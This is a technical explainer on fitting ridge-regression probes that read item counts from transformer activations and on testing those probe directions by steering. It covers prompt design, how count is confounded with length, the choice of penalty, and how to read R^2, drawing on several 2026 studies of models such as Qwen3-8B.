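# Ridge-regression probes for counts in transformers, and whether their directions can steer counting

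## What a count probe reads, and what steering adds

A count probe is a small statistical model that estimates, from the internal activations of a transformer language model, how many items a prompt contains. It is usually a ridge regression, which predicts the count as a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant and is fitted with a penalty that keeps the weights small. Interpretability researchers fit such probes to find out whether a model that miscounts still represents the correct count internally. The probe's weights also define a direction in activation space. One form of steering pushes the activations along this direction while the model runs. This tests whether the model's answer depends on what the probe reads, which the probe alone cannot show.

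### From the prompt to the answer

A language model given the prompt "[apple, banana, cherry]: how many items?" first splits it into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. A common word, a comma or a bracket is usually one token, while a rare word may take several. The model keeps a vector for each token, and its layers update that vector one after another. This running vector is called the residual stream at the token's position. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model that Garcia probes in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026), has 36 layers and a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, and each of its residual stream vectors contains 4,096 numbers.

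Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions, and the MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both blocks add their output to what is already there:

$$h \;\to\; h + a \;\to\; h + a + m$$

Here $h$ is the vector that enters the layer, $a$ is the attention output and $m$ is the MLP output. Each block adds its output to the vector, so what an early layer adds can remain at the end unless a later block cancels it.

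Attention in these models only runs backwards. The vector at "apple" can't contain anything about "cherry", but the vector at "cherry" can reflect all three fruits, so the item positions could in principle carry a running tally. The last token of the prompt, here the question mark, can draw on everything before it. This is the answer position. (Chat models wrap the prompt in a template, so their last token is often a formatting marker instead. Its role is the same.)

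After the last layer the model normalises the vector at the answer position and multiplies it by the output matrix, which has one row $u_v$ for every vocabulary token $v$. The result is one score, or logit, per token:

$$z_v = u_v \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h)$$

If the row for "3" produces the highest score, a model that always picks its top token prints "3". Only the vector at the answer position enters this last step, so a tally at "cherry" has to reach the question mark through attention before it can affect the first token of the answer.

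Researchers can also carry out the last step early, by applying the final normalisation and the output matrix to the vector at an earlier layer, such as layer 20. This method, called the logit lens, shows which token the model would favour if the remaining layers did nothing. When Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, applied it to Llama-3.2-1B on a list of ten repeated words, the top token was not a number until layer 13 of 16. The earlier layers may still contain the count, because the lens misses any count stored in a form that the model's output matrix doesn't pick up.

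### Linear probes and their origin

A linear probe avoids this restriction because it has a readout of its own:

$$\hat n = w \cdot h + b$$

To build a count probe for the running example, a researcher writes many lists of different lengths, runs each through the model, and saves $h$ at one chosen layer and position. Without changing the model, the researcher then picks the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that $\hat n$ is close to 3 for three-item lists, close to 7 for seven-item lists and so on, and checks the result on lists not used in the fit.

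The method comes from image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached a separate linear classifier to each layer of a network. Their probes predicted categories rather than numbers. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the probe's error on held-out images fell almost monotonically from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the deepest of the sixteen blocks they measured.

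A smaller result of theirs matters more for counting. They fitted probes to a network for recognising handwritten digits before training it, and its random layers still reduced the probe's test error from 8% to 2%. The untrained network's own answers are arbitrary, so a probe can do well on a system that makes no sensible use of the information.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, extended the idea to continuous quantities in language models, using ridge regression. They ran tens of thousands of headlines and names of places, historical figures and artworks through the Llama-2 models, saved the residual stream at the last token of each, and used it to predict latitude and longitude or a date. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the probe explained about 91% of the variance in the coordinates of held-out places around the world, but only 36% for places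 within New York City. Nonlinear probes did barely better. Count probes follow the same design, but they read a quantity the model has to work out from the prompt, such as the number of fruits in a list, rather than a fact it stored during training, such as a city's location.

### Decoding, use and editing

If a probe returns 3.02 for the apple prompt and does about as well on lists outside its training set, the count is decodable from that layer and position. A stronger claim is that the model uses the count, meaning that its answer would change if someone removed or replaced this information. Steering tests the more specific claim that the model will print "5" if we shift the state along the probe direction until the probe returns 5.

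It is easy to slide from decoding to the other two, and a toy case shows why the step fails. Imagine that the final state at the answer position has just two coordinates. An "exact" coordinate always equals the true count. A "rough" coordinate holds a tally that is sometimes off, and the digit rows of the output matrix have non-zero entries only for the rough one. On a seven-item list the state might be (7, 6). A probe fitted on many such states would put nearly all its weight on the exact coordinate and return 7, while the model prints "6". Raise the exact coordinate to 9 and the probe returns 9. The model still prints "6". (This ignores the final normalisation, which rescales the whole vector, but the point survives it.)

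The probe may also compute a number that the model never represents as a number. Gurnee and Tegmark give the example of a model that only marks which country each city belongs to. A probe could multiply each country marker by that country's latitude and add the results, which would place every city near the middle of its country using geography stored in the probe's own weights. They checked for this by leaving whole countries out of the fit. The errors grew but stayed well below chance, which they count as weak evidence for a real spatial representation. Similarly, a list of three fruits comes with two commas and a certain prompt length, so a count probe that adds up traces of punctuation could score as well as one that reads a cardinal number.

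Even if the model uses the count, editing one probe direction may do nothing. The model may read the tally from the item positions, in which case the copy at the question mark is a by-product. It may also keep several copies, so that editing one leaves the others in place. A successful edit doesn't fully prove that the model normally uses the count either, because a large enough push that overlaps with the output row for "5" will raise the score of "5" whatever the model normally does with its count. Steering therefore adds evidence about cause and effect under a particular edit, and the strength of that evidence depends a lot on the size and place of the edit and on what comparable random edits do.

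Gurnee and Tegmark say that good prediction by a probe does not imply that the model uses the information, and they tested for use by intervening on a neuron. They searched for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe, and chose one in Llama-2-7B whose activity correlates at 0.77 with the release dates of artworks. The prompts stated that a work "was written in 19", so the next token had to supply the decade. Holding the neuron at different fixed values changed the predicted decade for a song, a film and a book. They ran nine random neurons from the same layer for comparison. This shows more than a probe score could, but only for one neuron and three works.

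For counts, the evidence from probing and steering often conflicts. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues found that a ridge probe at the answer position usually recovers the true count even when the model answers wrongly. They caution that this does not prove that the output matrix uses the probe's coordinates. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (2026), Dai and Fan reset the count coordinate at the answer position in six models and almost never changed the answer, while a shift across all item positions changed the answer in three of the six.

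### How far current models can count

Nearly all current models can count three fruits. To find where counting fails, Dai and Fan gave 205 language models sequences of identical items, normally the letter "a" separated by commas, and asked for the count as a single integer. They tried each length once, in ascending order from one, and accepted only the exact number. A model's counting capacity is the length up to which it returns the exact count more often than not.

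They estimate it from the whole record of right and wrong answers. The fit assumes one success rate above one half up to some length and another below one half after it, and the capacity is the switch point that makes the observed record most likely. The position of the first mistake would have been a poor substitute, since in 284 of their 296 measurements the model gave an exact answer again at some greater length. (There are more measurements than models because many models ran both with and without reasoning.)

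The median capacity is 50 items. The highest is 627, from Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on, on a test with a maximum of 3,000. Accuracy falls abruptly, typically from above 80% to below 20% over a stretch about a tenth as long as the capacity. The median capacity has grown slowly, from 35 for models released in 2023 (only four of them) to 56 for those released in 2026, while the median context window, the amount of text a model accepts, grew from about 12,000 tokens to a million. Newer models don't always count further. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 618, Opus 4.7 reached 158 and Opus 5 reached 179. Repeated scans of one model can differ by 20 to 30%, so small gaps between models mean little, but the drop after Opus 4.6 is far larger.

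Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off, where reasoning means writing out intermediate text before answering. The median change in counting capacity was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Capacity rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two. With reasoning on, sixteen models reached their output limit before they failed at counting. Quadrupling the limit raised the median change to only one item, though ten of the sixteen still had no settled capacity.

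Their explanation is that a model can write "40 so far", but nothing in a row of identical letters marks where item 40 was. This is an interpretation, though a control experiment fits it well. Claude Sonnet 5, with a capacity of 89, could follow a chain of about 300 links in which each word named the next. These figures are for models without tools, so they don't apply to a model that can count by running code.

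The capacity also depends on how the items are formatted. Claude Sonnet 5 counts to 89 when commas separate the letters but only to 19 when section signs do. Across 16 models and 11 formats, differences between models still account for about 77% of the variation in log capacity, so the ranking of models is fairly stable even though each model's capacity changes with the format. The open models that researchers can probe tend to be small and fail at low counts. Qwen3-8B has a capacity of 25 without reasoning, Llama-3.2-3B has 24, and Llama-3.2-1B has 2.

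### Four kinds of counting task

"Counting" covers several tasks in this literature, which place different demands on a model. In Venkatesh's prompt, "apple" appears ten times in a row, so the model doesn't have to select which items to count, and nothing distinguishes one item from the next. Ait Hou and colleagues use lists of different words, as does the running example, so each item is distinguishable. In both tasks the count normally rises with the length of the prompt, so a probe could succeed by tracking prompt length.

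In Garcia's main task, the model counts named entities among distractors. A passage mentions cats along with similar animals such as dogs, and the model must count only the cats. It can't infer the count from length alone, because Garcia varies the passage length separately from the number of cats. Dai and Fan built a stripped-down version, with a target symbol scattered among other symbols. Six open models answered only 10 to 48% of these prompts correctly, at counts they handled reliably when all the items were identical.

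Counting the letters in a word, such as the r's in "strawberry", also differs because the items are smaller than the tokens. The model receives the word as one or a few tokens, with no separate position for each letter, so a probe may have no item position to read. Ait Hou and colleagues explicitly distinguish this task from their own.

A result on one counting task is weak evidence about another, even within a single model. In Venkatesh's experiments, Llama-3.2-1B answers 8 for ten repetitions of "apple" but correctly answers 10 for ten different words in the same space-separated format.

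## Choosing the prompts and the activations to read

Before fitting a count probe, a researcher chooses which counts to include and how often, how much to vary the items and the wording, which token position and layer to read, and whether to label each prompt with the true count or the model's answer. A poor choice usually causes problems by letting something other than the count predict the label.

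### Range, balance and variety of prompts

The range of counts should run past the point where the model starts to fail, because a probe that recovers the count adds little if the model answers every prompt correctly. Ait Hou and colleagues use lists of 3 to 15 items. Qwen2.5-32B correctly counted all 20 of their lists of ten common words, but only one of the 20 lists of eleven. The range also depends on the tokenizer. Qwen3-8B writes 10 and above as two tokens, so Garcia uses only counts from 1 to 9 in the experiments that write a probe's prediction into the scores of the digit tokens.

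Each count should appear about equally often, because otherwise a probe can do well by guessing near the common ones. Even when the full set is balanced, the prompts the model got wrong may not be. For Qwen2.5-32B, 69% of the cases in which the probe was right and the model wrong had 11, 13 or 15 items. Ait Hou and colleagues therefore compare their probes' accuracy on errors with that of a rule that always guesses the most common true count among those errors. The rule is right 11 to 26% of the time, depending on the model, compared with about 8% on the full set of thirteen lengths.

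It is harder to decide how varied the prompts should be. Using one repeated letter and one template gives only one prompt per count, which left Dai and Fan's basic test with between 28 and 71 usable vectors per model, each with thousands of coordinates. For a later experiment, they combined eight items (letters and short words such as "cat") with two delimiters to get several vectors per count. But variety also makes the count harder to find. Garcia measured how much of the total variance in the last-layer state at the answer position came from differences among prompts with the same count. The share was 84% in entity counting, where the things to count, the distractors and the phrasing all varied, and 56% in a task with one uniform list template. A probe that does well on varied prompts has found the count despite these differences, so its score is more informative than the same score on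 a single template.

Garcia's main benchmark varies the prompts systematically. A passage mentions 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 12 cats, and the prompt asks "How many cats are in the passage?" Every count appears with each of three levels of distractor animals, four passage lengths and three spacings of the cats:

$$6 \times 3 \times 4 \times 3 = 216 \text{ conditions}, \qquad 216 \times 20 \text{ samples} = 4{,}320 \text{ prompts}$$

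Each count therefore has 720 prompts. Garcia puts 70% of the prompts in the training set and 30% in the test set, and keeps only the mix of difficulty levels equal between them. On average, 14 of a condition's 20 samples land in training and 6 in the test set. This split is the weak point, because nearly every test prompt has the same count, distractor level, length and spacing as some training prompts. How similar those prompts are depends on how much the wording changes from sample to sample.

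This matters because the training set has 3,024 prompts while each activation vector in Qwen3-8B has 4,096 coordinates. A probe with more weights than examples could partly learn to recognise conditions and look up the count for each. The ridge penalty limits this, but a test set of near-duplicates wouldn't show how much of it remains. Holding out whole conditions, such as every passage of one length, would be safer. Garcia does something like this in a second, natural-language set, which combines eight categories of things to count (dogs, tools, cars and so on) with eight templates and keeps three of the categories out of training.

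Ait Hou and colleagues give every model the same prompts so that they can compare models. Each prompt is a fixed English instruction followed by a bracketed list of items separated by spaces. They draw 20 lists for each combination of the thirteen lengths and five kinds of list, which gives 1,300 prompts. The five kinds are common English words, rare English words, nouns from one other language, nouns from several languages mixed together, and random strings of consonants and digits.

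The kinds differ a lot in how many tokens an item takes. With Qwen's tokenizer, the example lists of eleven items run to 11 tokens for common words, 31 for rare words and 49 for random strings. All seven models in the main comparison were still more accurate on random strings than on common words, so extra tokens alone don't make counting harder here, though random strings are also easier to tell apart. The spread is useful for checking whether a probe tracks tokens rather than items. If it does, a probe fitted on common words should overshoot badly on random strings.

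The main probes, however, use a separate set of 520 prompts, 40 per length, with only common words. In the examples, each of these words is a single token, and the lists contain no distractors. The number of items, the number of tokens in the list and the position of the closing bracket all rise together.

### Separating the count from the length

The most obvious alternative explanation for a good count probe is that it reads prompt length. A transformer has to track token positions to handle word order, and the position of the last token gives the length of the prompt. When longer prompts hold more items, a probe that reads only position will predict the count. In Dai and Fan's basic test, every extra letter adds the same number of tokens, so length rises linearly with the count. Their probes at the answer position reach an $R^2$ of 0.94 to 0.999 on counts left out of the fit, but these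 scores are equally good evidence that the activations encode prompt length.

($R^2$ is one minus the ratio between the probe's summed squared error and that of always guessing the mean count. Perfect predictions give 1, guessing the mean gives 0, and anything worse is negative.)

A small example shows how to pull the two apart. Suppose the task is to count a target letter among other letters, and a researcher writes lists with 2 targets among 8 letters, 4 among 12, and 6 among 16. Call the number of targets $k$ and the total length $L$. A predictor that knows nothing but the length,

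$$\hat k = \frac{L-4}{2}$$

gets all three right. They are only the diagonal of a larger grid, however, in which every count appears at every length. The table shows what the same formula predicts across the grid, with the original three lists in bold.

| True count | $L = 8$ | $L = 12$ | $L = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 2$ | **2** | 4 | 6 |
| $k = 4$ | 2 | **4** | 6 |
| $k = 6$ | 2 | 4 | **6** |

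The formula has an $R^2$ of 1 on the diagonal. On the whole grid, it is right in three of the nine cells. Its squared errors add up to 48, while always guessing 4 would give 24, so $R^2 = 1 - 48/24 = -1$. Refitting the formula to the whole grid raises $R^2$ only to 0, because the average count is 4 at every length, which makes a constant 4 the best length-only predictor.

The grid doesn't rule out every alternative explanation for a high probe score. An attention head that spreads its weight evenly over the list outputs roughly the share of target letters, $k/L$. On this grid, a linear predictor with no tally of the targets reaches an $R^2$ of 0.63 from the share alone and 0.91 from the share and the length together. A high score on a grid therefore shows that length isn't the whole explanation, but the probe may still be estimating the count from cruder quantities like these.

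Dai and Fan ran a grid of this kind on six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. They varied $k$ and $L$ independently and stayed within the range where each model counts identical items reliably. Separate probes recovered the count with an $R^2$ of 0.70 to 0.99 and the length with an $R^2$ of 0.37 to 1.00. A probe that read only length would score about zero on the count, so these models carry information about the number of targets. The lower count scores are weaker evidence, because a probe that read the share of targets could also score well above zero. The 0.63 from the toy grid is only a rough guide to that score, since Dai and Fan used different grids.

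Dai and Fan also compared the directions of the count probe and the length probe. The absolute cosine between the weight vectors, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they lie on the same line, ranged from 0.01 to 0.42. They call the directions nearly orthogonal. That fits the low end of the range, which is about what random directions in 4,096 dimensions would typically give, but 0.42 corresponds to an angle of about 65 degrees. With that much overlap, moving the state along the count probe's direction also changes the length probe's output, which complicates any steering experiment that uses that direction.

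The grid probes' predictions, rounded to whole numbers, matched the exact count in only 19 to 29% of trials but were within one item in 43 to 86%, so the probes read an approximate magnitude. The probes fitted on identical items didn't work on the grid at all. They might have been reading length, or the count might have moved to a different direction when the row changed from uniform to mixed, and the result doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

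Varying the distractors can also break the link between count and length, without a full grid. In a related test of accuracy, Dai and Fan hide a target digit in short runs among distractor runs whose number and lengths vary widely, so the length of the row doesn't predict the answer. Garcia's factorial benchmark crosses passage length with the count, which offers similar protection if the finished prompts follow the settings. Twelve cats take more text to describe than one, so the actual number of tokens could still rise with $k$. Regressing $k$ on the number of tokens would show whether it does.

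### The answer position or the item positions

The answer position is the natural place to look for an explanation of the model's answer if the model answers at once. With Garcia's chat-format prompts, Qwen3-8B tends to begin with a marker that opens its reasoning, and the first token is the correct digit in only 22% of cases, so the model doesn't produce its count at the last prompt token. Dai and Fan avoid this problem by running their probes in a mode that makes the model give the integer immediately.

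The order of the prompt affects what the vectors at the item positions can contain. Ait Hou and colleagues put the question before the list, so the vector at each item can reflect the instruction to count. One of Garcia's natural-language templates puts the story first and ends with the question "How many dogs did I see?" Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the vectors at each mention of a dog can't reflect that question. They may contain a tally of dogs, but only as one of many things that a later question could be about.

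Dai and Fan read the activation vector at each item separately and label it with the running count, so the third item gets a 3 and the fourth a 4. One long sequence provides all the vectors, since later items can't affect the vectors at earlier ones. The probes reach an $R^2$ of 0.93 to 0.99. But in a row of identical letters, the running count is the same as the item's position, so a probe that detected only position would do equally well.

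Garcia's layer-by-layer probes instead average the vectors at all the mentions of the target:

$$\bar h = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{i \in E} h_i$$

Here $E$ is the set of token positions that mention a cat. Averaging gives one vector of fixed size however many cats there are, which is convenient, but it also does some of the model's work. To form the average, the researcher must already know which tokens are cats, and picking them out from the dogs is a large part of the task. Averaging can even turn a running tally into a total. If the first cat's vector contains a 1, the second a 2 and the last an $n$, the average contains

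$$\frac{1 + 2 + \dots + n}{n} = \frac{n+1}{2}$$

and a linear probe recovers $n$ by doubling this and subtracting one. A sum would be much worse than an average. Anything the cat vectors have in common would appear $n$ times in it, and the probe could read the count off an untrained network.

At layer 0, the probe on the averaged activations already has an $R^2$ of 0.977. One layer of attention is enough for each mention to pick up its position and a rough mix of the tokens before it, and averaging could turn this information into a good estimate of the total. The score is therefore consistent with much of the counting happening in the averaging, but it doesn't establish this, since it would look the same if the model had a real tally after one layer.

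On the easy prompts the layer-0 probe scores only 0.664, which looks like a collapse. Most of the drop probably comes from the range of the labels. Elsewhere in the paper Garcia describes counts of 1 to 3 as easy, and with equal numbers of each their variance is 0.67, against 14.5 for the full set of six counts. If the same definition holds here, the typical error works out as

$$\sqrt{(1-0.977)\times 14.5} \approx 0.58 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{(1-0.664)\times 0.67} \approx 0.47$$

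Measured in items, the probe is therefore slightly more accurate on the easy prompts. An error of half an item is hard to notice from an $R^2$ of 0.977, but the lower score shows that it is large when the task is to tell one cat from two. At layer 3, where the overall $R^2$ peaks at 0.997, the same calculation gives errors of about 0.2 items for both sets.

Decoding does not require averaging in this model. On counts from 1 to 9, a probe on the answer position at layer 2 reaches an $R^2$ of 0.993, and its rounded prediction is correct for 96% of the test prompts. The average and the answer position differ more when Garcia applies the logit lens to 500 prompts and checks which number from 1 to 20 scores highest. At the lens's best layer, the correct number scores highest in 23.4% of cases with the average and 41.6% with the answer position. Garcia points out that no position in the network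 ever holds the averaged vector. The average is therefore a poor guide to what the output matrix receives, and a steering experiment based on it has no single place to apply an edit.

### Layer and label

Saving activations from several layers and fitting a probe to each takes little extra work. Ait Hou and colleagues probe every layer, as does Garcia, while Dai and Fan probe four, at about a quarter, a half and three quarters of the depth and at the end. The layer should be chosen on prompts outside the test set, because the highest of many noisy test scores is biased upwards. Garcia selects layer 2 using the averaged vectors and then reads the answer position at that layer. This needs a separate check, because the best layer for the averaged vectors may not be the best for the answer position.

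Whether the probe's label is the true count or the emitted number matters when the model makes mistakes. On correctly answered prompts the two are the same, so an accurate probe may be reading either the count or an answer the model has already computed. To find the part of the state that carries the answer, Dai and Fan kept only the prompts each model answered exactly, 300 to 1,000 per model. That selection suits a study of the output, but it can't show that a model represents the correct count when it outputs a wrong one.

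Ait Hou and colleagues fit one probe to the true count and another to the integer the model emitted, both on the last-layer state at the answer position. On prompts the models got wrong, the first probe recovered the true count in 85 to 96% of cases, depending on the model, and the second recovered the emitted integer in 40 to 76%. So the true-count probe isn't just decoding the model's answer. The gap is widest for the Qwen models and narrower for OLMo and Llama, whose wrong answers concentrate on a few integers.

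These activations can encode the wrong answer clearly even if a ridge probe fits the true count better. For single-digit answers, the model's output matrix always recovers the emitted number from them. For answers from 10 to 15, the first token can be the same "1", and the second digit comes one step later. A ridge probe has to place all the answers along one straight scale. If a model replies "12" to lists of 11, 12 and 13 items, the emitted number moves in steps while the true count rises evenly, so a straight scale fits the true count better.

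## Fitting the ridge regression and reading its error

Fitting a count probe to saved activations takes little compute. Ait Hou and colleagues fitted one at every layer in about two minutes of CPU time per model. Setting the penalty strength takes more care, as does telling from the error whether the probe has found the count or only a rough estimate of it.

### The ridge solution

Put the saved activation vectors into a matrix $X$, with one row for each of the $N$ prompts and one column for each of the $p$ coordinates, and put the counts into a vector $y$. Subtract the average from each column of $X$ and from $y$. Ridge regression picks the weights $w$ that minimise

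$$\|y - Xw\|^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2$$

The first term is the summed squared error on the training prompts. The second is the penalty, and the researcher sets its strength $\lambda$. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so $X^\top X w + \lambda w = X^\top y$, which gives

$$w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y, \qquad b = \bar y - w \cdot \bar h$$

where $\bar y$ is the average count and $\bar h$ the average activation vector. The penalty leaves the constant $b$ alone. Under a very strong penalty the probe therefore predicts the average count for every prompt, rather than zero.

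Suppose a probe reads a single coordinate, where lists of 2, 3 and 4 items have centred activations of −1, 0 and 1. Both $X^\top X$ and $X^\top y$ equal 2, so $w = 2/(2+\lambda)$. With no penalty, $w$ is 1 and the fit is exact. With $\lambda = 1$, the predictions are 2.33, 3 and 3.67, which still round to the right counts. If the activations are ten times smaller, they contain the same information, but an exact fit needs a weight of 10, and with $\lambda = 1$ the weight is only about 0.2. The predictions are then 2.98, 3 and 3.02, which all round to 3.

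When the vectors have more coordinates than there are prompts, an equivalent dual form is quicker to compute:

$$w = X^\top (X X^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} y$$

When Garcia fits a probe to 800 prompts with 4,096 coordinates each, the dual form requires inverting an 800 × 800 matrix instead of a 4,096 × 4,096 one. It also shows that $w$ is a weighted sum of the centred training vectors, so the probe direction lies in their span.

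### What the penalty shrinks

The singular value decomposition $X = U \Sigma V^\top$ splits the activations into perpendicular principal directions $v_j$. The training prompts have a total squared spread of $\sigma_j^2$ along each one. As *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) derives, the ridge weights are then

$$w = \sum_j \frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_j^2 + \lambda}\,(u_j \cdot y)\, v_j$$

Ridge regression multiplies the unpenalised fit's component along $v_j$ by $\sigma_j^2/(\sigma_j^2+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$, a direction with $\sigma^2 = 100$ keeps 99% of its weight and one with $\sigma^2 = 1$ keeps 50%. In the three-list example, $\sigma^2$ fell from 2 to 0.02, so the share kept fell from 67% to 2%.

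So the penalty mostly removes directions in which the activations vary little. This works well if the large variations encode the count and the small ones are noise, but that may not be true. In Garcia's entity-counting task, most of the variance comes from differences among prompts with the same count, so topic and wording could easily fill the largest principal directions and leave the count in smaller ones.

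The penalty also depends on units. Doubling the scale of a coordinate halves the weight it needs and cuts its contribution to the penalty to a quarter. Many researchers therefore standardise the coordinates first. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, do this for probes that detect yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a text is sarcastic. They subtract each coordinate's mean $\mu_j$ and divide by its standard deviation $s_j$, computing both from the training prompts only so that no information leaks from the test set. After the fit they convert the weights back with

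$$\omega_j = w_j / s_j$$

because steering edits the original activations, not the standardised ones. Standardising puts the coordinates on an equal footing, but not the principal directions. A count signal spread thinly over thousands of coordinates stays small next to whatever else those coordinates share, and a coordinate that contains only noise grows to the same size as the rest.

Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, keep the original coordinates and rescale the penalty instead. They express $\lambda$ as a multiple $\lambda_{\text{rel}}$ of the largest variance along any direction. A direction with a fraction $r$ of that variance then keeps $r/(r+\lambda_{\text{rel}})$ of its weight whatever the scale of the layer, so one grid of penalties works at every depth. Ait Hou and colleagues set the raw $\lambda$ to 1 for all seven models and every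 layer, which makes the penalty weaker wherever the activations are larger.

### Interpolation and held-out counts

Each training prompt gives the probe one equation to satisfy, $w \cdot h_i + b = y_i$. If there are fewer prompts than coordinates and the centred vectors are as independent as they can be, $X^\top X$ has no inverse and infinitely many choices of $w$ satisfy all the equations exactly. This is true for any labels, so an unpenalised probe could fit random numbers as perfectly as the counts. Dai and Fan point out that the $R^2$ on the training prompts is therefore meaningless in their basic test, which has far fewer vectors than coordinates. Adding $\lambda I$ makes the matrix invertible and singles out one solution, but a weak penalty still leaves a nearly perfect training fit, so only the error on prompts outside the fit is informative.

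Such errors usually come from five-fold cross-validation, which means splitting the prompts into five parts, fitting on four, predicting the fifth, and repeating until each part has been predicted once. Ait Hou and colleagues do this with their 520 common-word lists. Each test list then has about 32 training lists of the same length, so a probe can succeed even if the activations contain no number line.

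Suppose that every count $k$ has its own direction $g_k$ of length one, perpendicular to all the others, and that a list of $k$ items puts the state at $g_k$. The probe

$$w = \sum_{k=3}^{15} (k - 9)\, g_k, \qquad b = 9$$

returns exactly $k$ for every list. Nothing in these states puts 11 between 10 and 12. The order comes from the probe's weights, much as the geography could in Gurnee and Tegmark's example of a model that only marks countries. Now leave all the 11-item lists out of the fit. The weights have no component along $g_{11}$, and for an 11-item list the probe returns the average of the other counts, about 8.8. If the states did lie in order along a line, the same fit would put the missing count in its place.

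Holding out whole counts separates these two cases, and Dai and Fan build all their folds this way. Ait Hou and colleagues add it as a check. With every 11-item list left out, their probe still rounds to 11 in more than 70% of cases, and the same is true for 12, 13 and 14. Thirteen unrelated categories couldn't produce that. For comparison, their ordinary five-fold probe on Qwen2.5-32B is right in 75 to 88% of cases at these four lengths. (Leaving out 3 or 15 would test extrapolation, which is harder.)

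### Choosing the penalty

Researchers normally choose $\lambda$ by trying a grid of values and keeping the one that predicts best on held-out prompts. *Ridge Regularization* (2020) points out that one singular value decomposition gives the solution for every $\lambda$, so even a long grid takes little extra computation. Garcia chooses $\lambda$ by five-fold cross-validation. Gao and colleagues compared tuning with a fixed penalty on six models and six datasets, and found that tuning raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on average across layers. That result is for yes-or-no concepts, and I know of no reason to expect the same gain for counts.

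Like the layer, $\lambda$ has to be chosen on prompts outside the test set. For each count, Shaffy and colleagues have 48 combinations of a letter pair and an instruction. They fit on 24 of these, choose the layer and $\lambda$ together on another 8, refit on all 32, and test once on the remaining 16. This separation matters because they choose among 1,258 candidate probes, from 37 places in the network and 34 penalties. However, all the counts appear in all three parts, so the test measures whether the probe works on new combinations of letters and wording, not on new counts.

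Increasing $\lambda$ changes the direction of $w$ as well as shortening it, so a value chosen for accuracy isn't necessarily the best one for steering.

### When the count needs large weights

Shaffy and colleagues report an example of a probe underfitting, a less familiar risk than overfitting. They use Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open-weight model with 36 layers. Each prompt contains a row of 256 letters, such as E's scattered among F's, and asks for the number of E's, from 0 to 256. The probe takes the model's activations at the answer position as input.

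In all three repetitions, the selection procedure picked the output of the first layer and a $\lambda_{\text{rel}}$ of $10^{-7}$. At that setting, a direction with a ten-millionth of the largest variance still keeps half its weight. After rounding, the chosen probes gave the exact count on an average of 66.6% of test prompts. Shaffy and colleagues then kept this layer, varied the penalty, and recorded the length $\|w\|$ of the weight vector.

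| Probe | Average $\lVert w \rVert$ | Rounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest to reach 50% | 1,202 | at least 50% |
| Shortest to reach 60% | 1,542 | at least 60% |
| Shortest to reach 65% (two of three runs) | 1,711 | at least 65% |
| Most accurate | 2,341 | 67.1% |
| No penalty | 3,440 | 63.3% |

Accuracy first rises with the norm and then falls. The 67.1% is slightly inflated because this probe was chosen by its score on the test prompts, but the shape of the curve doesn't depend on that. The fall is ordinary overfitting, and it is mild because the fit used about 8,200 prompts for 2,560 coordinates, so even the unpenalised probe couldn't fit them all exactly.

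The rise at the start has the same explanation as the three-list example. If one more E raises the prediction by 1, the state moves by $1/\|w\|$ along the probe direction, which is about 0.0004 for the most accurate probe. A strong penalty prevents the large weights needed to magnify such small steps.

Shaffy and colleagues connect the small steps to crowding, in which the states for neighbouring counts get closer together as the counts rise. In the final layer, the average distance between neighbouring counts is 0.45 times as large for counts from 91 to 100 as for counts from 1 to 10. The chosen probe's accuracy also falls as the count rises, from 76.5% for counts up to 10 to 62.3% for counts from 91 to 100. But the crowding builds up with depth, and this probe reads the first layer's output.

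I think the prompt design offers a simpler explanation for the large norm. If an attention head averages over a row of 256 letters, each extra E changes its output by only 1/256 of the difference between the two letters. If the probe reads these equal but tiny steps, it needs large weights even where no counts are crowded, and its success after a single layer is weak evidence that the model has counted anything. The norm also depends on the scale of the activations, so it is hard to compare across layers or models. Shaffy and colleagues claim only a trade-off among the ridge probes they tried, not a minimum norm for every possible probe.

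A linear classifier avoids some of this difficulty because it doesn't need the counts to be evenly spaced along one line. It has a separate weight vector for each count and only has to give the right count the highest score. For a one-layer attention model, Shaffy and colleagues prove that a classifier can handle any length with weights of bounded size, whereas a regression on softmax attention needs weights that grow with length. *RepProbe* (2026) uses such a classifier on video models that count repeated actions. Trained on 1,000 clips with counts from 1 to 20, it was more accurate than the models' own answers. It is less convenient for steering, though, because it gives twenty weight vectors instead of one direction along which the count rises.

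### From $R^2$ to whole numbers

Papers on count probes often give $R^2$ as their main result. As with Garcia's easy prompts, what it means in items depends on the spread of the counts. In general, the typical (root-mean-square) error is

$$e = \sqrt{(1 - R^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

and for equally common counts from 1 to $M$ the variance is $(M^2-1)/12$. That is 6.67 for counts up to 9 and 833 for counts up to 100. Rounding gives the right answer when the error is below one half. The last column of the table shows how often this happens if the errors follow a normal distribution around zero.

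| Counts | $R^2$ | Typical error | Right after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 95% |
| 1 to 9 | 0.993 | 0.22 | 98% |
| 1 to 100 | 0.99 | 2.9 | 14% |
| 1 to 100 | 0.999 | 0.91 | 42% |
| 1 to 100 | 0.9999 | 0.29 | 92% |

An $R^2$ of 0.99 is thus enough for near-exact counting up to 9 and useless for exact counting up to 100.

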